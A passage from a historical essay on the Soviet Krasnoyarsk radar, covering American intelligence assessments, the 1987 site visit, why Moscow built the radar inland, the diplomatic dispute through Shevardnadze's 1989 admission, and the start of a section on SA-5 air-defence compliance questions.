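or about 66 kilometres at a distance of 3,000 kilometres. A radar can place a target more finely than its beam width, perhaps ten times more finely, but several kilometres of error is still a lot when an interceptor has to find a warhead. Krasnoyarsk could have told other radars where to look. It could hardly have guided the interceptors itself.

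The Soviet radars near Moscow were something of a counterexample to the argument about the single face. Dog House and Cat House lacked Pushkino's four faces, but American analysts still classed them as battle-management radars. One face would have been enough for a station that tracked warheads at long range and passed on the tracking data.

Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, also raised the radar's vulnerability in a written answer to Senator William Proxmire. He said that such radars were large, fixed and open to direct attack, so the value of a defence that relied on a few of them would always be in doubt. American officials had made much the same point about the Moscow radars in 1971. Gates said only that some analysts thought the radar less suitable for missile defence than others did, not that it was unsuitable.

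The split was not simply between the CIA and the Pentagon. Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's national intelligence officer for strategic programmes, testified that data from the radar could "feed an ABM system" through other radars nearer the interceptors. He added that this capability did not mean Moscow intended to build a nationwide defence.

Sceptics told Gelb that the station had no interceptors near it and no protection against nuclear blast. Senior officials replied that the Soviet Union could add both later. That was true, but it made their suspicion very hard to test, because a photograph showing that the site lacked these things could not rule it out. Photographs of other places might have helped more. A working defence would have needed interceptors and guidance radars across the country, and analysts could have looked for signs that factories were producing them.

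Four years after the discovery, the US government had still not settled whether the radar was for early warning or missile defence. The draft answers for Senator Helms that Staples circulated in August 1987 state that Washington had made no finding that all radars of this class were for battle management, and they mention "differences of view" about how well the radars could support a widespread defence. Officials could still accuse Moscow of a violation once they had ruled out space tracking, because the radar was illegal at Krasnoyarsk for either of the other purposes. But they needed to know which purpose it served to decide how worried to be. The evidence favoured early warning, though it did not exclude some use in a later defence.

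### The visit of September 1987

In September 1987 Soviet officials let a group of Americans inside the radar: three Democratic congressmen (Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody), four congressional staff members and two scientists. Anthony Battista, an electronics expert on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, was the best qualified of the group to judge a radar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), the group spent about four hours at the site and saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building. They took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of videotape, and brought home concrete samples.

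They reported that the building work was shoddy, that the radar was at least two years from completion, and that it was unlikely ever to serve a missile defence. They had looked for walls reinforced against nuclear blast and found none. Moody also saw no sign that the station would have its own power supply, which a radar needs to keep working after an attack cuts the electricity lines.

Satellites could not easily have supplied this information, but it did not separate the explanations as cleanly as the congressmen thought. Moody himself wrote that an early-warning radar should also have hardened walls and independent power, so if their absence counts against battle management, it also counts against early warning, though less heavily. *Radar enigma*, a commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, objected that every radar has to stand above ground, whatever the risk, and that Soviet builders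 rarely cared about finish. It also argued that Soviet strategy relied on striking first, so a fragile radar might be good enough to deal with the few American missiles that survived. This argument depends on a disputed reading of Soviet military writings, which nothing inside the building could have confirmed or refuted.

After walking through the station, Battista concluded that the radar was most likely for early warning and would not be very good at it. Moody, who had also walked through it, agreed that early warning was the best fit, "judging from location alone", though the location had already been known for four years. Both men leaned towards the answer that the satellite interpreters had given in January 1984.

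The delegation's main argument was that the Soviet Union was not yet in violation, because the radar did not yet work and so had not been "deployed". The State Department rejected this, and a spokesman said the new information had not changed its view. *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, a critical article in the Los Angeles Times, noted that the American government took "deploy" to mean placing something at a location, so an unfinished radar would count. The treaty's wording leaves some room for either reading, and the delegation could not settle the question by touring the building.

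The visitors' most useful discovery may have been that equipment was missing. The article described the station as a hollow shell, with no antennas and no equipment to send or receive signals. But in 1983 American interpreters had watched workers stack antenna modules to the top of the transmitter's face. A French satellite picture from late 1986 seemed to show a covering on the receiver that would let radar waves through, but by 1987 the receiver was covered with corrugated metal, which blocks them. Connectors were missing from an electrical panel whose screw holes looked used, and somebody had apparently cut off the cables to the gauges.

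The cut cables and the change of covering suggest that workers had begun to dismantle the station, or at least to salvage its contents, though the modules seen in 1983 may have been only frames that never received their electronics. Soviet officials told the visitors that construction had slowed. Podvig dates the halt in construction to the year of the visit, so the Soviets were probably already abandoning the radar when it was estimated to be two years from completion.

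## Why the Soviet Union built it there

Soviet planners put the radar near Krasnoyarsk mainly to save money. Two former Soviet officials said so after the Cold War, and CIA analysts had reached the same conclusion by 1986. This explanation also fits the other evidence better than the alternatives do. But the planners knew about the periphery rule and had a way around it in mind, so the violation was not innocent.

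### The decision of 1979

The radar was part of a long programme to modernise the Soviet warning network. Podvig dates the programme to 1972, when designers drafted a combined system of satellites and radars that would give Soviet leaders time to launch their own missiles before American warheads arrived. In 1976 and 1977 planners proposed new antennas at four sites of the older network. The plan the government approved in September 1979 added a new site near Krasnoyarsk to cover the gap towards the northern Pacific. According to the Los Angeles Times, American analysts had concluded by 1985, roughly correctly, that Soviet planning must have begun at least five years before the radar's discovery, at the height of détente.

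The radar's manufacturers had first recommended Norilsk, in the Arctic, and Yakutsk, in eastern Siberia. Published accounts treat both sites as lawful, though neither city is on the coast. Yakutsk is about 750 kilometres from the Sea of Okhotsk, so the United States might also have complained about a radar just outside it, though with a weaker case.

The Ministry of Defence objected to the cost. Michael Krepon, an American arms-control scholar, explains in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that builders at Norilsk would have faced brutal weather and had no infrastructure. Neither city had a rail link to the rest of the country, and both stand on permafrost, a poor foundation for a building 86 metres high. The Krasnoyarsk region had railways, electricity and heavy industry.

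Planners also believed that one inland radar could replace two nearer the frontier. A radar of this type covers a fixed angle of about 110 degrees, so it covers a longer stretch of frontier the farther back it stands. On a flat map, a radar 500 kilometres behind a straight coast covers about 1,400 kilometres of that coast, and one 1,000 kilometres behind it covers about 2,900. However, the radar farther inland gives later warning because of the curve of the earth. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 1987 that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the job legally.

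Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who both played important parts in Soviet arms-control negotiations, described the decision in their 1995 book *The Big Five*, which Krepon quotes. They wrote that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff tipped the balance towards Krasnoyarsk, and that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". They added that nobody at the time could have imagined such serious political complications.

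Former Soviet officials have some reason to say the site was chosen to save money, since that is less embarrassing than preparing to fight a nuclear war. But the CIA's analysts had no such reason, and they reached the same conclusion. The journalist David Hoffman (2010) reports in *The Glasnost tours* that their June 1986 paper on the radar said the site was chosen because it was close to transport, which saved money. The paper stayed secret until 2000. Fifteen months after the CIA finished it, the Los Angeles Times still reported that nobody in the United States knew why the radar was built there.

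### The cover story

The Soviet military called the station OS-3. The OS series was for space-surveillance sites, while early-warning sites normally had an RO designation. OS-1 was Mishelevka, near Irkutsk, and OS-2 was Sary-Shagan. Podvig lists space-surveillance radars at both, along with early-warning radars that joined the Soviet warning system in October 1976. A site with an OS number could therefore also be used to detect missile attacks.

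Podvig writes that the Soviet Union hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the new radar as one for space surveillance. The planners cannot have expected to hide a building of that size from American satellites for good. They must have assumed that the Americans would detect the station but fail to identify it, because they would be unable to prove what it was for.

If Soviet planners meant to pass the radar off as a space-tracking station, they did little to make the claim believable. The builders reused the early-warning design from Pechora and pointed the antennas at the gap in the warning network. A few changes to the antennas would have made the space-tracking claim harder to dismiss, but they would have added to the cost, and the site had been chosen to save money.

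By 1986 at least one official in Moscow privately acknowledged that the radar conflicted with the treaty. On 24 December Vitaly Katayev, who worked in the department of the Communist Party's Central Committee that oversaw defence, wrote his superiors a point-by-point note on a recent speech by Robert Gates of the CIA. In the passages translated by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced into Soviet territory. He added that Soviet officials had given the Americans numerous explanations based on space tracking, which the Americans disputed. He had just written that the antenna covered a direction of missile threat, though he didn't call these explanations false.

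Katayev's note is good evidence of what Central Committee staff knew in 1986 but weaker evidence about 1979, because the translated passages don't cover who chose the site or what they thought the treaty allowed.

The Soviet leadership was less frank than Katayev. The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* is a memorandum that six senior officials signed on 21 November 1987, including the defence minister, the head of the KGB and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Eleven months after Katayev's note, they still described the charge that the radar was for early warning as an American accusation and put "violations" in quotation marks. Hoffman takes Shevardnadze's signature as a reason to doubt his later claim that the leadership needed time to learn the truth. The signature shows that he knew about the dispute, but not how much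 he knew about the radar's purpose, which the memorandum never states.

Who approved the cover story remains unclear. Savel'yev and Detinov write that Ustinov and the General Staff settled the site, so they are also the most likely to have invented the space-tracking story. But Ustinov died in 1984, and the published evidence does not show whether the story was part of the 1979 decision or officials added it later. It also does not show whether Leonid Brezhnev, who had signed the treaty, understood that his government was about to break it. The diplomats who defended the radar in Geneva may have believed the cover story.

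### Breakout, economy or honest mistake

A government can break a rule like Article VI(b) for different reasons. It may be preparing to break out of the treaty, in this case by building the slowest part of a nationwide missile defence in advance. It may knowingly break the rule because compliance is expensive. Or it may misread the rule in good faith.

The case for breakout has some support in Soviet history. Podvig thinks the first Soviet warning radars, which went into service in 1970, were mainly meant to alert Moscow's missile defences, and he notes that Soviet designers worked on a national missile defence until 1967. The Pentagon therefore had some basis for linking warning radars to interceptors. But Soviet engineers had serious trouble making the two systems work together, and from 1972 the purpose of the warning programme was to let Soviet missiles launch in time.

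The order of events also counts against breakout. A ministry that wanted an inland radar to manage a missile defence would have asked for one from the start, but the manufacturers first proposed sites much nearer the edge of the country, and the ministry objected to the expense. Planners who wanted to track warheads across the interior would also probably have put more than one radar there in the 1979 plan. By the coordinates and directions in Podvig's list, Krasnoyarsk had about 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory in front of it, and none of the other new radars had more than about 700.

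In April 1985 the physicist Michael Lewis proposed a more limited military motive in The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar*. He suggested that the radar was a hedge against an American first strike:

1. About 75 percent of Soviet warheads were on land-based missiles. Most of the others were on submarines, which were active only 10 to 15 percent of the time.
2. The Trident D-5, a new American submarine missile, would be accurate enough to destroy missile silos. Together with the existing Minuteman III missiles, it could in theory destroy over 95 percent of the Soviet land-based force.
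3. If an attack destroyed all the land-based missiles, the Soviet Union might keep only 150 to 250 of its roughly 8,000 warheads, plus at most another 300 if many of its bombers escaped.
4. A defence of the silos could save some of the missiles, and the radar was the part that builders had to start years ahead.

The fear was reasonable, and between 1968 and 1970 Soviet designers had worked on schemes to defend missile fields. But the dates fit poorly, because the government approved the radar in 1979 and the D-5 did not go to sea until 1990. The radar can't have been a hedge against the Strategic Defense Initiative either, because Soviet builders had been at work for about two years when Reagan announced that American missile defence programme in March 1983.

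Lewis also offered a weaker version, in which the radar would give Soviet commanders enough warning to launch their missiles before American warheads hit them. That is plausible, but it describes an ordinary early-warning radar. It explains why Moscow wanted a radar facing north-east, but not why it put the radar so far inland, where the warning would come later.

Others found the site itself suspicious. Gertz quoted Robert Jastrow, an American physicist, who said that the radar was fairly close to a large field of Soviet ICBMs and that its function was "unmistakable". But missile bases and radars both need railways and electricity, so we would expect to find missile bases in the same parts of Siberia as a radar built cheaply.

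The best evidence for an honest mistake is that Soviet engineers did not sharply separate missile warning from satellite tracking. They had developed their first warning radars from space-surveillance radars, and the 1972 design called for every large radar in the network to track satellites too. An official who knew this could have persuaded himself that Statement F covered Krasnoyarsk. But a sincere misreading is hard to reconcile with the debate over sites. If officials had thought the treaty allowed the same radar at a convenient place inland, they would not have needed to consider Norilsk, with its permafrost and its winters. Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff in 1979, was also an expert on the treaty, having been a member of the Soviet delegation that negotiated it.

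The remaining explanation is that the Soviet Union wanted to save money. The planners probably expected an objection but thought the cover story would deal with it, which would fit Savel'yev and Detinov's remark that nobody foresaw serious trouble. The radar's modest importance may have encouraged them. Podvig thinks the north-eastern gap was not a serious problem, because the only American missiles that could come through it, the Trident C-4s on submarines in the Pacific, could not destroy hardened targets such as silos. A ministry might well refuse to pay for two remote stations on permafrost to close such a gap.

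The memorandum of November 1987 offers some further support. As a last resort, the six officials were willing to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries gave up their right to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. Lewis had imagined Moscow using the nearly finished radar to threaten a breakout and extract concessions. The officials did hope to trade it for something, but they wanted to keep the treaty in force. This is better evidence of the aims of Mikhail Gorbachev's government than of those of Ustinov's ministry eight years earlier. The documents quoted here do not rule out the possibility that Ustinov and the General Staff chose the site for its price and also liked the idea that it could one day help a missile defence.

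### What the motive changes

In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) argued that the dispute over the radar "boils down to a question of the interpretation of intent". As a legal matter this was wrong, or at least loosely put. The treaty restricted early-warning radars whatever the reason for their location, so Washington needed to establish the radar's purpose and not the planners' motive. But the motive affected what Washington should expect next and what it should do about it:

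| Motive | What to expect next | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a breakout | Interceptors and guidance radars in other places | Search for them, prepare ways to overcome a defence, consider leaving the treaty |
| Saving money | More violations wherever compliance is expensive and an excuse is available | Insist on removal, so that cheating costs more than it saves |
| Honest mistake | Compliance once both sides agree on the meaning | Clarify the rule in the Standing Consultative Commission |

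Washington might have abandoned a treaty that the Soviet Union still wanted to keep if it had mistaken a radar sited there to save money for the start of a breakout. If it had instead treated a real breakout as a misunderstanding, it would have used its warning time to discuss wording.

Satellite images could not establish why the Soviet Union built the radar there, because the building would have looked the same in all three cases. The images showed a railway nearby and no interceptors, which probably helped the CIA reach its conclusion. But a planner preparing a breakout would also have wanted a railway, and could have added interceptors later. Stronger evidence had to come from people who knew about the decision or from their papers, and Americans obtained little of it before 1989.

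Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, gave a reason to demand the radar's removal without waiting for that evidence. The Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987) records his discussion with Yevgeny Velikhov, the Soviet physicist who arranged the American visit to the site. When Velikhov pointed out that the radar was not operating, Nitze replied that the limits on radars existed to give early warning of a breakout, and that this warning was "slipping away" while the two sides waited. His point holds even if planners put the radar inland purely to save money, because a later Soviet government could decide to use it for missile defence much faster than the United States could respond.

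## From protest to admission, 1983 to 1989

Soon after finding the radar in July 1983, the United States asked the Soviet Union to stop building it. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner on the SCC, made the request in Geneva, and his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, rejected the charge as "groundless". Soviet builders kept working for another four years. Moscow then offered to dismantle the radar if certain conditions were met, dropped those conditions in September 1989, and admitted the violation a month later. Demolition began only in May 1990.

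### The exchange in Geneva

Gertz reported the exchange in 1985 from a secret American report that administration sources had given his newspaper, so this is the American account of it. Starodubov claimed that the radar would track the flights and landings of Soviet crewed spacecraft and help verify that both sides were keeping their obligations in outer space. His answer covered both uses that Agreed Statement F allowed anywhere in the country, space tracking and national technical means of verification.

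Starodubov referred specifically to crewed flights, and the Americans could check that claim. A vaguer one about satellites in general would have served him better. Ellis replied that the radar was in the wrong place and faced the wrong way to observe a Soviet crew's launch, entry into orbit or landing. The geography supports Ellis. The launch sites lay to the west of the radar, behind or beside its antennas (Gertz's article mistakenly puts them to the east). Soviet crews flew in orbits tilted about 52 degrees to the equator, so even at the northern end of its path, a spacecraft 300 kilometres up would barely have entered the radar's view.

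The commissioners got no further. In December 1986 Baroness Young, a British minister, told the House of Lords that the United States had still not received a satisfactory reply (Hansard, 1986). By July 1988 the Americans had raised the issue of the radar at eight commission meetings.

Richard Perle of the Pentagon thought the SCC was the wrong place for the dispute. He told the Los Angeles Times in 1985 that it was a technical forum for ambiguities, whereas "the problem is violations". Many in the administration wanted to scrap the commission. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that Reagan's first administration played down the commission, and that accusations in the press left it less room for useful talks. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, considered the radar an isolated case that the two sides could settle by negotiation. They may have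 been too hopeful, because the commission could arrange a quiet retreat only if the Soviet government wanted one, and Starodubov had refused even to pause construction.

### The public charge

Reagan made the accusation public on 23 January 1984, in a report that Congress had required. The Reagan Library (1984) publishes his covering message and a fact sheet. The report covered seven issues, from toxin weapons to the notice given of a military exercise, and officials graded each finding by the strength of the evidence. They were certain of some violations and called others "probable" or "likely". They concluded that the radar "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty because of its siting, orientation and capability.

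In February 1985 Reagan dropped the qualifier "almost certainly". He told Congress, in the report published by the Reagan Library (1985), that Moscow had neither explained nor corrected the activities he had listed a year before. The lack of an explanation was fair evidence, though not proof, because a government that needed the radar for its space programme could have described what it was for. The one detailed claim Moscow had made was also false.

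The reports also used the radar to support the suspicion that the Soviet Union might be preparing a missile defence of its whole territory. In February 1987 the administration issued six findings on the ABM Treaty, which are in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, and Reagan repeated this suspicion after each one. Only the finding on Krasnoyarsk was a firm charge of violation. He described the evidence on mobile components and on the rapid reloading of launchers as ambiguous, and the evidence on anti-aircraft missiles as insufficient. The suspicion therefore depended heavily on one radar, which the CIA's analysts thought was for early warning.

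By then, few people in the United States disputed the charge of violation. Reagan later reported that the House of Representatives had voted 416 to 0 in May 1987 for a resolution declaring that the radar violated the treaty, and that the Senate had called for its removal.

Reagan's first concrete reprisal came in May 1986, when he announced that the United States would stop observing the limits on offensive missiles and bombers in the SALT agreements of the 1970s. He gave the pattern of Soviet violations as his main reason. The United States exceeded the limits that November by deploying its 131st bomber with cruise missiles. More American bombers might make a Soviet defence less useful, but they did not restore the warning time that the United States had lost because of the radar.

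### What a material breach would have allowed

American officials had disagreed since at least 1985 about how to respond. The Pentagon wanted "offsetting violations", the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted old charges cleared up before any new agreement, and the State Department put its faith in clearer treaty language and continued talks. In 1988 they had four main options:

| Option | What it allowed | Difficulty in 1988 |
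|---|---|---|
| Protest | Demands for correction in the SCC, between ministers and in public | Five years of protest had not removed the radar |
| Proportionate response within the treaty | Any military, political or diplomatic measure the treaty permitted | No agency had one ready |
| Declaring a material breach | Suspending some or all of the treaty | Others would see it as a step towards leaving |
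| Withdrawal under Article XV | An end to all the limits after six months' notice | The Soviet Union could build defences sooner |

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which the United States had signed but not ratified, defines a "material breach" as the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of a treaty. In July 1988, Colin Powell sent Reagan a staff paper, with *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, on what declaring a material breach would add. The United States had already declared a violation, so it could respond in any way the treaty permitted, but it would have to declare a material breach to suspend even one clause.

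Declaring a material breach would not have freed the United States from its obligations immediately. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other party and normally wait three months for objections. If the other party objects, the two must seek a settlement, and the dispute can go to a conciliation commission set up through the UN Secretary-General. Giving notice of withdrawal under Article XV would have been simpler, and probably quicker if Moscow contested the charge. But withdrawal would have ended the whole treaty, whereas a material breach would have let Washington suspend only part of it.

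### Why Reagan did not declare one

Reagan's senior advisers argued about the radar for 43 minutes on 6 July 1988. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, they all accepted that it was a serious violation. They disagreed about whether an unfinished radar could be a material breach and about what Washington would gain by declaring one.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, Attorney General Edwin Meese, and William Burns, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, all wanted a declaration. They reasoned that Soviet builders had already used up some of the warning time the treaty was meant to provide. Meese compared the halt in construction to a burglar climbing back out of the window after he has already committed a crime. Carlucci warned that if Reagan did not act on such a clear case, no later president would. Twenty senators, including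 Republican leader Bob Dole, had also written to Reagan to urge a declaration.

William Webster, the director of the CIA, also considered the radar a material breach. But he told Reagan that the Soviets had probably chosen the site to fill a gap in their early warning, because the places nearer the edge of the country were "wasteland".

General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on. Even then, he said, the United States would still have time, because Soviet crews would have to calibrate the radar and connect it to other systems. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, also thought the radar had to be working for a breach to be material. Publicly, however, the government held that an unfinished radar already counted as deployed. The two positions are compatible only if a violation can begin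 with construction and become material later.

The opponents' best argument was that Washington had no response ready to follow a declaration of breach. Powell admitted at the meeting that, five years after the discovery, the government was "kind of short on programmatic responses", and no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. Sofaer had warned that if the United States declared a breach and then did nothing, it might lose the political ability to act later. Paul Nitze said the practical consequences of a declaration would be "zero" and expected Moscow to use the Vienna procedures to tie Washington up for years.

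State Department officials also thought patience was working. Construction had stopped the previous October, and Soviet officials had hinted that they might dismantle the radar as part of an arms agreement. The CIA estimated that repairing the station and bringing it into operation would take three to four years. Max Kampelman, an adviser to the department, asked what had happened recently to justify a harsher charge, and nobody had a good answer.

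In August Reagan followed the State Department's advice for the time being. According to Powell's later memorandum, he decided not to declare a material breach before or during the treaty's five-year review, due in Geneva that month. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 312*, he instructed the delegates to warn that a declaration might follow. He also ordered the Pentagon to work out possible responses by 1 November.

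He never made the declaration. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on his last weeks in office quotes his diary entry for 18 January 1989, two days before he left. He wrote that there was no time left to change the charge to a material breach.

### Missile defence and the strategic arms talks

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) made it harder for others to trust the American complaint. The ABM Treaty limited what the programme could test and deploy, so the administration was accusing Moscow of breaking an agreement that some of its own members wanted to abandon. Reagan's science adviser, William Graham, told him in a memorandum that the treaty and SDI were "fundamentally inconsistent" and that the country would have to find a way out of it. He also recommended declaring a material breach. When the advisers discussed possible responses on 6 July, Meese suggested deploying SDI.

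Other officials hesitated partly to protect SDI. Powell's staff paper warned that Congress might respond to a declaration with a law keeping the United States in the treaty, and that such a law could restrict SDI. In June, two aides had told Vice President George Bush that the public would ignore the legal distinction and might see only an attempt to void the treaty, according to a second State Department editorial note.

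When the Geneva review ended on 31 August with the radar still standing, some members of the American delegation reacted with "undisguised glee", as Edward Ifft (1988) reported to colleagues at the State Department in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. He did not give their reasons, but a violation was more useful to anyone who wanted to leave the treaty if it remained uncorrected.

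Both governments also tied the dispute to the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which aimed to cut long-range nuclear weapons by about half. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev insisted that any cuts depend on limits to SDI. Reagan refused to conclude a START treaty until the radar was gone. In a sense, both governments were holding up START to protect the ABM Treaty, Moscow against SDI and Washington against the radar.

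### From a halt to an offer

Moscow's first real concession was to stop building the radar. Soviet officials dated the halt to October 1987, and so did Webster when he briefed Reagan. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* gives October 1988, which must be wrong because the advisers were already discussing the halt in July of that year. The CIA also had some independent evidence of the halt, since nobody had repaired damage from the previous year's weather. Washington did not consider the halt enough, because Soviet builders could resume work where they had left off.

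In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's chief arms-control expert, publicly offered to dismantle the radar in a way the United States could verify. In return, Washington would have to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Karpov did not repeat an earlier demand that the United States scrap its radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England. He still denied any violation.

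At most, the American threat to declare a material breach explains the timing of Moscow's public offer to dismantle the radar. The six senior officials who signed the Soviet memorandum of November 1987 were already willing to make much the same trade eight months before that offer. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* suggested that Moscow was reacting to a recommendation by Reagan's advisers to declare a breach, but the minutes show that the advisers had split and recommended nothing.

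Washington would not make concessions to get a violation corrected, especially not a promise that would restrict SDI for a decade. Ifft thought a more modest deal was possible, in which Moscow would dismantle the radar and the two governments would state jointly that the treaty was working satisfactorily. He believed Karpov had missed the chance for such a deal at the Geneva review. Karpov opened the review by saying he was prepared to tear down the radar or its equipment in exchange for a joint statement, but ended it by claiming he had no authority to offer this.

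Yuri Roslyakov, one of Karpov's colleagues, was franker in private. On the last day of the review, he told Ifft that the radar was "a stupid mistake". Over lunch a week later, he said that the people responsible were dead and that Moscow could not accept a solution that humiliated Gorbachev, who was not to blame. He wondered whether it might be better to settle the matter with the next American administration.

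Ifft wanted to let Gorbachev save face by agreeing on technical criteria to distinguish satellite-tracking radars from missile-defence radars. He also thought that the lack of such criteria in 1972 had made the Soviet cover story possible, and that somebody could use the same story again if none were agreed.

### How much to tear down

In September 1988 Gorbachev proposed turning the station into an international centre for space research. George Shultz, the secretary of state, asked Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, whether this meant dismantling the radar first or adding research equipment to it. According to the State Department's record of their talks, Shevardnadze answered that scientists would decide what to keep. He asked why, even supposing the radar had violated the treaty, anyone would destroy it if it could be useful to science.

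Their experts then disagreed about how much of the radar had to be destroyed. Karpov's side offered to destroy the transmitter's antenna face and keep the building, and Karpov talked of mounting a dish antenna in its place. Burns wanted both the transmitter and the receiver demolished, according to State Department notes of the next day's meeting. He did not mind if the Soviet Union reused the electronics.

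In *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, Nitze and Timbie explained the American demand with two tests: the site must no longer be able to give early warning, and rebuilding a radar there must take as long as the negotiators had expected in 1972. Removing the antenna would meet the first test, but the second also required demolishing the buildings, because a large empty building facing the right way would save a future government years of work. Power plants and offices could stay, since they would do little to speed up rebuilding. By the end of the year, American officials wanted the foundations destroyed too.

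In October the Soviet government handed the station to its Academy of Sciences. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* reported that the government was willing to discuss altering or dismantling some of the structures but still did not admit a violation. The transfer did not change what the station could do, and Washington called it unsatisfactory. A West European ambassador in Moscow told the newspaper that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to force an admission and the Soviets just as determined to avoid one. This was a little unfair to the Americans, whose written demands from that summer and autumn were for demolition and did not include an admission.

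### The admission and the demolition

In September 1989, Gorbachev gave up the conditions in a letter to George Bush, by then president. Shevardnadze then told James Baker, the new secretary of state, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that Moscow would dismantle the station completely. At the same meeting he dropped the demand that a START treaty wait for limits on American missile defences, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reported.

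Shevardnadze made the admission on 23 October 1989, while reviewing Soviet foreign policy before the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, he said the station was as big as an Egyptian pyramid and "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He called it a blunder that had made Washington wary of further agreements. He also asked who had decided to spend millions of roubles on it, when demolition would cost still more.

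Shevardnadze said that the leadership had needed about four years to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled it. That period began in 1985, when he and Gorbachev came to power, two years after the first American complaint. His claim may be true of the early part of the period, but it is hard to believe of the last part, because by August 1988 a Soviet negotiator was already calling the radar a stupid mistake. He was right, though, that the decision to build it was not his.

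The speech confirmed the central American charge, that the radar's location was illegal. In the reported passages, he did not say that the radar was meant to direct interceptors, so Pentagon officials who believed it was could not cite the speech as proof.

The promise and the admission date from 1989, but the demolition came later. Some accounts wrongly place it in 1989 too. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported on 29 May 1990 that work had begun, and an American source said that the first evidence of it was only days old. The work was apparently still going on the following winter, because on 15 January 1991 the newspaper Rabochaya Tribuna printed letters from readers who wanted it stopped. The American government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) translated the letters in *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991). One reader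 proposed housing people from the Chernobyl area in the settlement beside the radar, and another wanted to use the station to look for UFOs.

### Why Moscow gave way

The United States took 19 months after finding the radar to state flatly that it was a violation. Another 55 months passed before the Soviet Union promised unconditionally to remove it, and eight more before demolition began. Better evidence would hardly have shortened those 55 months, because by then Soviet negotiators were holding out for something in return for the radar and a way to give it up without disgrace.

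American pressure accounts for part of the reversal, though some kinds worked much better than others. Four years of protest did not stop construction. The threat to declare a material breach lapsed when Reagan left office, eight months before the unconditional promise. The refusal to sign a START treaty continued under Bush, and Shevardnadze told the parliament that removing the radar would open the way to that treaty. The refusal was effective only because the Soviet government wanted an agreement. In late 1983 Soviet negotiators had walked out of the nuclear arms talks in Geneva, and a threat to withhold a treaty would have meant little to them.

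Gorbachev's wish to preserve the ABM Treaty explains his 1988 offer, which would have bound the United States to the treaty for years. It explains the 1989 concession less well, since he gave up the radar without getting that commitment. He may have concluded that the radar had become a danger to the treaty, because Americans who wanted to leave could point to it. Shevardnadze made this argument, saying that "we are saving the ABM treaty" by taking the station down. He had also sought to protect the treaty at Jackson Hole, where, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession*, he insisted that Moscow could leave a START treaty if the United States broke the ABM Treaty.

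The radar was also worth very little by then. It had stood idle and damaged for two years and was still years from working, and in Podvig's view the gap it was meant to close was not serious. The Soviet Union therefore lost little by giving it up in 1989. But it would have lost only slightly more by doing so in 1987, so the radar's low value does not explain the timing.

The admission probably owed more to Soviet politics than to Washington. Shevardnadze used the radar to argue for openness and for giving parliament a say in defence decisions, and in the same speech he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan. Earlier leaders had decided in 1979 both to build the radar and to invade. Roslyakov had worried that a settlement would humiliate Gorbachev, but by blaming those leaders Shevardnadze could present the confession as a success of Gorbachev's reforms.

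## Suspected violations that satellites could not settle

The Krasnoyarsk radar was an unusually easy case for satellites because it was huge, slow to build and subject to a clear rule about its location. American officials suspected the Soviet Union of other violations that lacked at least one of these advantages, and Moscow made similar accusations against the United States. Several of these disputes stayed open for years, although both sides were watching closely.

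### Air defences that might also stop missiles

The ABM Treaty did not limit the number of anti-aircraft missiles, and the Soviet Union had thousands of launchers for them. An anti-aircraft system with a better radar or a faster missile might also hit warheads, so Article VI(a) barred both sides from giving air-defence equipment the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, or testing it "in an ABM mode".

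The first serious case concerned the SA-5, NATO's name for a long-range Soviet anti-aircraft missile. In 1973 and 1974 American observers noticed that one of its radars seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles descending into an ABM test range. A State Department report, printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), gives three possible explanations. The radar may only have been measuring the flight of the test missiles, as instruments on a range normally do, or Soviet engineers may have been adapting the SA-5 to missile defence or collecting data for a new system that could defend against both aircraft and missiles. The radar would have behaved much the same in each case.

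The United States raised the matter in the SCC in early 1975. Sidney Graybeal, then the American commissioner, later ranked it first among the eight complaints his side made about the 1972 agreements. The Soviet delegation denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and added that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or instrumentation.

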